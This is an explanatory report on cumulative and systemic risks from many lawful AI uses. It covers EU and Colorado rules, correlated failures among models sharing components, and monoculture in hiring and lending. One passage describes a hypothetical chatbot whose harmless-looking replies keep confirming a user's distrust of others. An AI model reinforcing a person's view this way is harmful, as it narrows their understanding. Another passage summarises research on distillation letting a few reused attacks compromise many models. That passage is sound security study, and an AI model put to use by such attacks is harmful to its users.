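# Cumulative and systemic AI risks from many individually lawful uses

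## Reviewing AI one use at a time, and the risks that need many uses

Most AI laws regulate particular uses. Lawmakers name a task, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, and set requirements for any system that performs it. The company behind each system checks it against those requirements, and a regulator may check the company.

Some harms arise only when many products share a model or a supplier, when systems react to one another, or when effects too small to matter in one place add up across an economy. Cumulative risk is the risk of harm from many small effects adding up. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market, stops working properly, rather than just one part of it. Either risk can grow even when each use is lawful.

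### From the model to the person it affects

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many different products. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the spread of these models largely to cost, because a business that adapts an existing model does not have to train a powerful one itself. EU law has a near equivalent, the "general-purpose AI model", which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into a variety of systems further along the supply chain.

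Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats AI models and AI systems as separate legal concepts. The difference is also practical, because someone has to give a model an interface, instructions and often some of their own data before a recruiter or a nurse can use it.

For example, a developer trains a foundation model and sells access to a software vendor, which uses it to make a hiring tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and ranks them. A supermarket chain buys the tool, and its recruiter, who has 400 applications, invites the top five applicants to interview. The applicant ranked sixtieth gets a rejection letter. Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the hiring system, the supermarket is the system's deployer, and the applicant, who deals only with the supermarket, is an affected person. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments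 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current text.

Real chains are often longer and more complicated. Hopkins and colleagues sketch a hiring chain in which a tool that reads scanned pages feeds a text extractor, which feeds a predictor of candidate quality, which feeds the hiring tool. Their healthcare example, an app that summarises doctors' visits, combines one company's language model with patient data from two unrelated hospitals. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two actual firms that each fine-tune OpenAI's models (train them further) on their own legal data. One company can also have several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a deployer of chatbots.

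Hopkins and colleagues represent chains of models and datasets as directed graphs, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever someone makes out of it. A company typically knows the components one arrow back, sometimes two, but generally not the whole graph. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes a similar observation about a customer-service chatbot whose model, hosting and safety filters come from different organisations.

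The graph also shows why it is not enough for a vendor to check its own suppliers. Two rival hiring tools that descend from the same model sit on separate branches, and neither is upstream of the other. A vendor could trace all its suppliers back to the beginning and never learn that its competitor has the same ones. Supply chains are not bad in themselves, and Hopkins and colleagues read their growth as a sign of a maturing industry, in which firms specialise and costs fall.

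### Rules that attach to uses

Use-based rules impose duties that depend on what an AI system is for, and regulators and companies apply them to each deployment separately. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has use-based rules for high-risk systems.

*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can become "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, as it does for some toys and medical devices. The second covers specific uses listed in the Act's *Annex III* under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, the list includes systems that filter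 job applications or judge a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

Whether an AI tool is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission has published examples from hiring. A tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk. A tool that helps a candidate rewrite a CV for a vacancy is not on the high-risk list, nor is one that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements. A tool that arranges interview times is part of recruitment but is exempt because it performs a "narrow procedural task". One vendor could build all four on a single foundation model without changing their classifications, because each tool is classified by its own purpose, regardless of what it shares with the others.

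The duties then attach to the individual high-risk system, and its provider has to show that this system meets them. (The Act also has rules for the models themselves, including a legal category called "systemic risk" that is narrower than the general idea and covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.)

Very little of the high-risk regime applies yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Duties for the listed uses had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*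 (2026).

High-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 could therefore serve private employers for years without undergoing the high-risk review.

Colorado has a law of the same broad type, but the state has changed it substantially. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments. The state repealed the act before it took effect, and the replacement omits both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal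 challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law governs automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, deployers must tell people in advance that they will use such a tool, explain an adverse outcome, and offer human review on request. The advocacy group EPIC objected, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), that the change removes important safety and testing requirements. The change also narrows what is reviewed, since an annual assessment at least looked at a system's effects over a year, while an explanation of an adverse outcome concerns one decision about one person.

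### What "individually lawful" means

A use is individually lawful if it would pass its own review, whether or not it is ever reviewed. Many uses never are. The CV-rewriting tool is outside the EU list, and even the tools on the list have no high-risk duties to meet before December 2027.

The condition that each use be lawful excludes many serious harms. A hiring tool that marks down women breaks discrimination law at the first employer that uses it, and a competent review of that one tool should catch this. But a use can pass review and still carry some risk of harm. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a reviewer who finds both to be low for one system has little reason to stop it, however many similar systems there are. Uses that are lawful individually may also be unlawful together. For example, if competitors each use a pricing tool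 that nobody would object to on its own, their combined use may still raise a question of competition law.

### One bank and the banking system

Financial regulators faced this problem long before AI. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), their idea of systemic risk reached policymakers most notably with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and gained force after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper quotes Kaufman and Scott's definition, one of the most cited, which says that systemic risk concerns "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components".

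The EU wrote its own definition of systemic risk into the 2010 regulation that founded the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU financial system as a whole. The original wording defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott's definition concerns what breaks, and the ESRB Regulation adds the requirement that the damage could reach people and firms outside finance.

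Checking each bank separately can miss risks to the banking system. Suppose two banks each have a one-in-20 chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. If both hold the same mortgages, and each fails exactly when those mortgages go bad, the chance that both fail is one in 20, which is 20 times higher. A supervisor who examines the banks separately would record a one-in-20 risk for each bank in both cases, and could not detect this difference from a single bank's books, however carefully they checked them.

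A bank in trouble may sensibly sell assets to raise cash. But if it has to sell fast, the sale pushes prices down and damages other institutions that hold the same assets, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee. Microprudential supervisors assess whether a single bank can survive a shock, while macroprudential supervisors assess what happens to everyone when many banks respond to the shock at once.

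Cecchetti and colleagues see present AI rules as mostly of the first sort. Company policies and the AI Act focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, which they find understandable but think may not go far enough on systemic risk. The comparison with finance is weak in one respect, however, because a financial supervisor knows fairly well which system to protect. With AI, the system may be a labour market, a hospital network or public debate, and for some of these nobody has settled what a breakdown would look like.

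### Four ways in which lawful uses produce an aggregate harm

Hacker and colleagues sort AI's systemic risks by where they arise: in one widely adopted model, in several models that fail together, in a model inside a large online platform, or in a model inside an institution such as a police force. The same mechanism can operate at more than one of these levels, and sorting by mechanism is more useful for working out what a reviewer would have to examine. The examples that follow are invented and only illustrate how the mechanisms differ.

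Small effects can add up over many uses of AI. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing forbidden, so an inspector could read every reply without finding one to object to. Over many conversations, however, the replies keep confirming the same account, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate, and they stress that repetition can also teach and support people. Effects can also add up across people, when a slight bias in one kind of answer reaches millions of users.

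Systems that share a component can have correlated failures, meaning failures that tend to coincide because they have a common cause. Suppose forty clinics buy transcription software from several vendors, all of which rely on one foundation model, and that model regularly confuses two drug names. Each clinic tests its software, finds a low overall error rate and reasonably accepts it. When a patient goes to another of these clinics for a second opinion, the second clinic's notes contain the same error, and the doctors take the agreement between the two records as confirmation.

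Systems can also react to one another, even if they share no component. Suppose two investment funds use trading programs from different suppliers, and each program has a sensible safeguard that sells if the price drops by five per cent. A minor dip sets off one program. Its sales push the price down far enough to set off the other, whose sales push it down again. Both programs work as their designers intended, and a test of either one against past prices might well have shown the safeguard reducing losses.

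Finally, institutions can gradually come to depend on AI. A town's benefits office adopts a system that drafts its decisions. The drafts are good, so the office stops teaching new caseworkers to write their own, and the experienced ones retire. Reviewers approve the system each year because it has performed well that year. When the supplier withdraws the product a decade later, nobody in the office can do the work. Cecchetti and colleagues include an extreme form of this among the potential features of AI, in which people rely on it so completely that they can no longer do the tasks themselves. They add that the consequences could be long-lasting even if the AI acts ethically throughout. An office in that position also cannot switch the system off and keep working when a fault common to all its users is discovered.

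## Why systems built on the same model fail together

In the example of the forty clinics, the doctors trusted two matching records because they assumed the records were independent. A second opinion is worth less when its errors are more strongly correlated with those of the first, and a short formula shows the effect.

Take N systems. Each makes an error with variance σ² (variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its average), and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

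Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. This is because each system's error has two parts. The first part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², belongs to that system alone. These separate parts are positive in some systems and negative in others, so they cancel in a large group. The other part, with variance ρσ², comes from whatever the systems have in common. It is the same in every system, so averaging does not reduce it. With ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of systems reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones would. In general, the limit is the reduction that 1/ρ independent systems would give.

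### Ten lenders and one good applicant

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If a wrongful rejection counts as 1 and an approval as 0, each lender's result has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The formula then gives the variance of the share of lenders that reject an applicant.

| Lenders' errors | Variance of the share rejecting | Chance that all ten reject |
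|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.009 | One in ten billion |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.0495 | Depends on the pattern |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 0.09 | 10% |

In every row, a good applicant who applies to ten lenders can expect one wrongful rejection, and a test of any single lender would find the same 10% error rate. The rows differ in how the errors are spread across applicants. With independent lenders, about 65% of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but practically all of them get a loan somewhere. With one shared model, 90% are never wrongly rejected, and the other 10% are rejected by all ten lenders. Whether that wrongs the excluded applicants is a separate question.

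The middle row has no single answer because ρ describes only pairs of lenders, and the chance of rejection by all ten depends on more than that. If the lenders all make the same decision about each applicant in a random half and decide independently about the rest, ρ is 0.5 and the chance of ten rejections is 5%. If the risk of rejection instead varies smoothly from person to person, following a beta distribution, the same ρ gives about 1.3%. Researchers who care about exclusion therefore tend to count joint failures directly.

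### Shared data, shared models and rival products

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farming, for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the term to systems that share only some parts, such as training data or a foundation model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components will fail the same people more often. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A score of 1 means these shared failures are no more common than expected, while the ten identical lenders would score a billion.

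Bommasani and colleagues first tested shared training data, using German credit records and US census records. On the census records, three models predicted whether each person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on the same sampled records or on separate samples of the same size from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were nearly identical under both conditions. There were exceptions, and the gap in shared failures closed as the samples grew. When failures were measured by racial group instead of by person, the scores were near 1, so an audit that compares only racial groups could miss individuals whom every model fails.

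The results for shared foundation models were less clear. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, some from scratch and some on CLIP, a foundation model for images. Under the hypothesis, the models built from scratch should have overlapped least in their failures, but they overlapped most. The researchers conjecture that these models picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only images they had seen, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

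The prediction was more accurate for text models. Failures overlapped most when the foundation model was unchanged and only a small classifier on top of it was new. But a method that leaves 99.92% of the model's parameters (its learned numbers) unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that changes them all. The models were small by present standards and the tasks were simple, but the results suggest that counting shared parts is an unreliable way to estimate correlated failure, since how a vendor adapts a model can matter as much as which model it chooses.

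Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used an audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The audit tested three rival systems for each of three tasks (judging the sentiment of a text, the emotion on a face and the content of a spoken command) on eleven datasets, every year from 2020 to 2022. On all eleven, the three rivals failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, for example, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. Independent errors would coincide on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three systems failed on 12.9%.

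Improvements to one product did little for the cases that all three products got wrong. When a system improved, on average only 10% of the errors it fixed were on cases that both rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment tool corrected 303 errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and none was on a case that both its rivals had got wrong.

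People also fail together. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists, the doctors' results coincided even more than the models' did. But only the models' results coincided more on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin. Neither this comparison nor the commercial audit followed real people from one decision-maker to the next. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later did so, using records of 3 million job applicants whose applications all went through one vendor's algorithms.

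### Language models that make the same mistakes

An employer might hope to avoid correlated failure by choosing a language model from a different company than its competitors use. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard from the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right.

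When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on HELM, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. There, coming from the same company predicted 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture predicted 7.6 points more. Models of similar size also agreed more. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than two weak models did, even after allowing for these features. The test predates the models now on sale, so it doesn't measure how often they agree.

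Some of the overlap was hard to foresee. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a buyer could have chosen both for variety and got almost none.

The same problem arises when one model checks another. Developers often have a language model grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that a model grader overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases, it especially overrated models from its own company.

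Models can also acquire the same weaknesses by learning from the same model. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how distillation affects security across a group of models. They estimated the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the group, and divided it by the number of models in the group. A low ratio means an attacker can reuse a few attacks on many models.

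In a group of eight models from five developers, compromising all of them took 5.4 attacks on average. After the models were trained on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it took 4.1, and after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, it took 3.8. In a less varied group of six, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Part of the decline could be because each model had become easier to attack. In a third group, of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3% and the group score by 15.0%, which suggests that their weaknesses also overlapped more. A better search for attacks might produce lower counts.

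### Forecasts, and whether people pick up the errors

The variance formula applies directly to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error on each question is its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

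With ρ = 0.77 and N = 3, the variance of the average is about 0.85σ², the same as averaging about 1.2 independent models. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is instead 1/ρ, the upper limit for any number of such models.

Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that were hard to predict rather than from bias the models share, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither tended to lean one way. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from 2014 research on other questions.

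Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved towards the answers the models would later give. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters were also skilled, and their combined forecasts were then much more accurate than the models', so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. Less experienced people might have more reason to. The influence may also have run from people to models. The forecasters' errors across five topics already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT, perhaps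 because the models had learned from human writing, but five topics are too few to settle this.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

All these measurements compare observed failures with a baseline, and the usual baseline assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose two unrelated models never miss a question in the easy half of a test, and each misses 40% of the hard half. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, so the baseline predicts that both will fail on 4% of questions. They actually both fail on 8%, even though they have nothing in common.

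*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors, and Manish Raghavan on the original monoculture paper. The three reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

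That could mean that much of the monoculture was never there. But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard and the flaw doesn't show up in the results, so monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be similar, the excess correlation disappeared. It came back as they added models from other companies.

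They also prove that a pattern of joint failures cannot by itself show whether a monoculture exists. For any pattern, someone can construct a set of hidden factors that, once accounted for, makes the models look independent. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, which factors should count as an explanation other than monoculture. They conclude that some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because models there grouped together by developer and differences between subjects such as mathematics and reading did not explain the grouping. They leave the question open for the HELM leaderboard.

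The objection to the baseline matters for explaining why the products failed together, and so for choosing a remedy, but it does not change the finding that all three commercial products failed on 12.9% of the spoken commands. A fourth product from a new company would also fail on those recordings if they were unintelligible, but it might not if the first three shared a flaw. Toups and colleagues anticipated the objection and chose the simple baseline because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. They had no trouble labelling the expressions themselves in a sample of face images that all three products had misread.

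In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) raise a different doubt, whether similar models exclude many people. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The models were similar, but a person was rarely left without a model that gave a different answer. Changing the instructions to a single model also produced some variety. Ten lenders using one foundation model with ten different prompts would therefore fall somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the table. Measuring how far apart they are would require data on their own decisions, because leaderboard scores cannot be used to measure this.

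### When retraining helps and when only new data does

Lenders that depend on the same data could still try to make their errors differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out mathematically when this is possible. They consider a method that produces several accurate models from one dataset, and ask how likely all of them are to misjudge the same person. That probability depends on where the error comes from.

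Sometimes models fail together because their training data leave out a group of people. Suppose a group of creditworthy people makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 100 past records has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing none of them. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject the whole group, because nothing in the records distinguishes its members from bad risks. Training again on the same records does not add the missing information. With 500 records the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%, and with 1,000 to about 0.004%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the joint error for a person to a level γ requires an amount of independent data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

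In other cases the data are good enough, but a model gets a person wrong because of randomness in training, which starts from random values and may process examples in random order. Retraining does help in these cases. Let q be the chance that one training run gets the person wrong, and let r be the chance that the prediction for that person changes when the data sample changes but the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible samples, the chance that k runs on the same sample all get the person wrong is at most (2q + √r)ᵏ. With q = 5% and r = 1%, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples, compared with 5% for three copies of one model.

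Methods with a small r need a lot of data, though. Cohen and colleagues think it is usually more efficient to divide the data and train each model on its own part. Each model then learns from fewer records, so a lender may give up some accuracy for a benefit that goes mostly to applicants whom the other lenders reject.

A shared foundation model adds another source of joint error, even if each lender adapts it with separate data. Suppose half the available foundation models would lead a lender to reject a particular good applicant 20% of the time, and the other half would never do so. If each of the ten lenders picks its foundation model at random, each has a 10% chance of rejecting her, and the chance that all ten reject her is again one in ten billion. If all ten use the same randomly picked model and adapt it independently, the chance is about one in 20 million, roughly 500 times higher.

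The gap widens when foundation models differ more sharply. If one model in ten always leads to her rejection and the others never do, each lender still has a 10% chance of rejecting her, but with a shared model the chance that all ten lenders reject her is also 10%. Repeating the adaptation would not help her, since every attempt would start from the same foundation model. A lender using a different foundation model might approve her if the two models do not share the flaw.

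## Shared screening tools in hiring and lending

Unlike the lenders in the earlier examples, whose decisions didn't affect one another, employers compete for the same people, since a candidate can take only one job. Kleinberg and Raghavan based their 2021 model of monoculture on this competition and showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of hires even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

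### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither can observe how good a candidate is, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. A firm can get its ranking from its own recruiters or from an algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

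Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whoever hires them. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor of 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

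| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each gets a hire of quality 123.9, slightly below the 124.1 they would have had if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

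The loss has two causes. First, when the firms share a ranking, the firm that hires second always gets the second name on the list. With separate rankings, when the two lists have different people at the top, the second firm gets its own first choice, who is better on average than its second choice. Second, a rival with a more accurate ranking takes the best candidate more often and leaves a weaker pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever rankings have these two properties, there is some algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

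The trap exists only if the algorithm is just a little better than the recruiters, though. In this example, it has to put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a less accurate algorithm, a firm whose rival had adopted it would do better to keep its recruiters, and a more accurate one would leave both firms better off.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest, at about 4% in one with two firms and under 1% in one with three. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a tool makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare.

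### Whether exclusion by every employer is a wrong in itself

The other main objection to monoculture concerns applicants. Systemic exclusion is the rejection of the same person by every decision-maker in a field. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this is a problem even if the excluded people have no race, sex or other such trait in common. They proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, set out this argument and Creel's later version of it, and reject both. (Raghavan is the co-author of the two-firm model.)

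Creel's version draws on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that excluded applicants could reasonably reject monoculture if some cheap, feasible alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to other people. She proposes that each firm add some randomness to its résumé screening. On her account, an applicant has had a chance at a job only if a human has considered the application.

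Suppose ten firms each interview 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If all ten use the same algorithm to choose, the same 100 people get every interview and the other 900 get none. If each firm instead interviews the algorithm's top 50 and picks another 50 at random from the remaining applicants, about 450 people get at least one interview.

Simply using different language models may do much less. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor matches for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error.

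Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a human reader matters much. An applicant rejected by the screening still had a chance beforehand, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think the main question is who gets the jobs.

If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms share a screening algorithm or use separate ones. Suppose candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways. C comes last in two of them, and so has a one in three chance of getting no job.

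If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires first. It puts A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, so A and B are hired and C is not in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C is also not hired in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C is therefore not hired in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one in three.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that separate algorithms can still exclude people, even though 90 algorithms are less likely to share a bias against a group than a single one is to have it. If each firm has a different first choice, someone whom every firm ranks second can end up jobless. Sharing one algorithm is riskier for groups that could be ranked at the bottom if every available algorithm puts some group there, but safer if none does. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination.

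The counting argument is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. If the burden is joblessness, Creel's test also counts against her position, because any alternative would only move that burden to other people. But the number of people who get an interview is not fixed, as the lottery example shows, so the dispute depends largely on how much an interview is worth to someone who doesn't get the job. The count also assumes that firms fill their vacancies, and Hedden and Raghavan note that some searches could fail if firms all pursue the same candidates.

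One algorithm might also reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm considers new credentials and recent work, and that accurate independent algorithms might keep choosing the same people too. Their argument here is theoretical, and they call for studies of real markets that move towards or away from monoculture.

### Which applicants go without

A shared algorithm changes which applicants end up jobless, even if the number of jobless people stays the same. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and applicants. An applicant's score is their true value plus a random error, and the firms either all use the same score or each use their own. Every firm makes offers to all applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level where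 the firms exactly fill their jobs.

One of their set-ups has jobs for half the applicants, true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5. With 25 independent scores, each applicant has 25 tries at a lucky one, so the cutoff has to rise to about 0.96. Their formulas then give these chances:

| Applicant's true percentile | Any job, shared score | First-choice job, shared score | Any job, 25 scores | First-choice job, 25 scores |
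|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 44% |
| 60th | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 40th | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With a shared score, a single error can leave a very strong applicant with no offers or get a weaker applicant any job they want. With 25 separate scores, the outcome depends on an applicant's highest score. Nearly everyone has at least one error in their favor, so the highest score is close to the true value plus 0.5 and separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly. Employers therefore get better staff, even if each firm's own score is much less accurate than the shared score would have been.

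Anyone who gets a job under the shared score gets their first choice, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. For an applicant at the 60th percentile, the trade-off is between a 60% chance of the best job with a shared score and a near-certain job, probably not the one they wanted, without one.

Extra applications help only when firms score applicants independently, so independent scoring favors people who have the means to send more. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

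These results depend on extreme errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later paper in which Peng and Garg show that if very large errors are common, choosing by the highest of many independent scores is no better than a lottery. The model also assumes that firms' errors are unrelated. The correlations measured between language models suggest that a real market of separate tools would get only part of the benefit.

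### What employers fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single tool can waste information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent scores hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate score. But firms did best when they shared the average of all the independent scores, called an ensemble. A firm using the ensemble draws on every firm's estimate of each candidate instead of only its own.

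They think the most serious objection to a shared tool may be the lack of exploration. An employer finds out how good someone is mainly by hiring them, so a candidate who looks weak at first may never get to prove otherwise. If all employers use the same tool, they all overlook the same person, but if they use several, one of them might hire her and find out how good she is.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which firms always took the most promising candidate available. Competition forced firms to go down their lists, but the shared tool still led to worse hires than separate tools did and left more uncertainty about who the best candidates were. An ensemble built from all the firms' initial information led to much better hires than either the shared tool or separate tools, and it identified the best candidates about as well as separate tools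 did.

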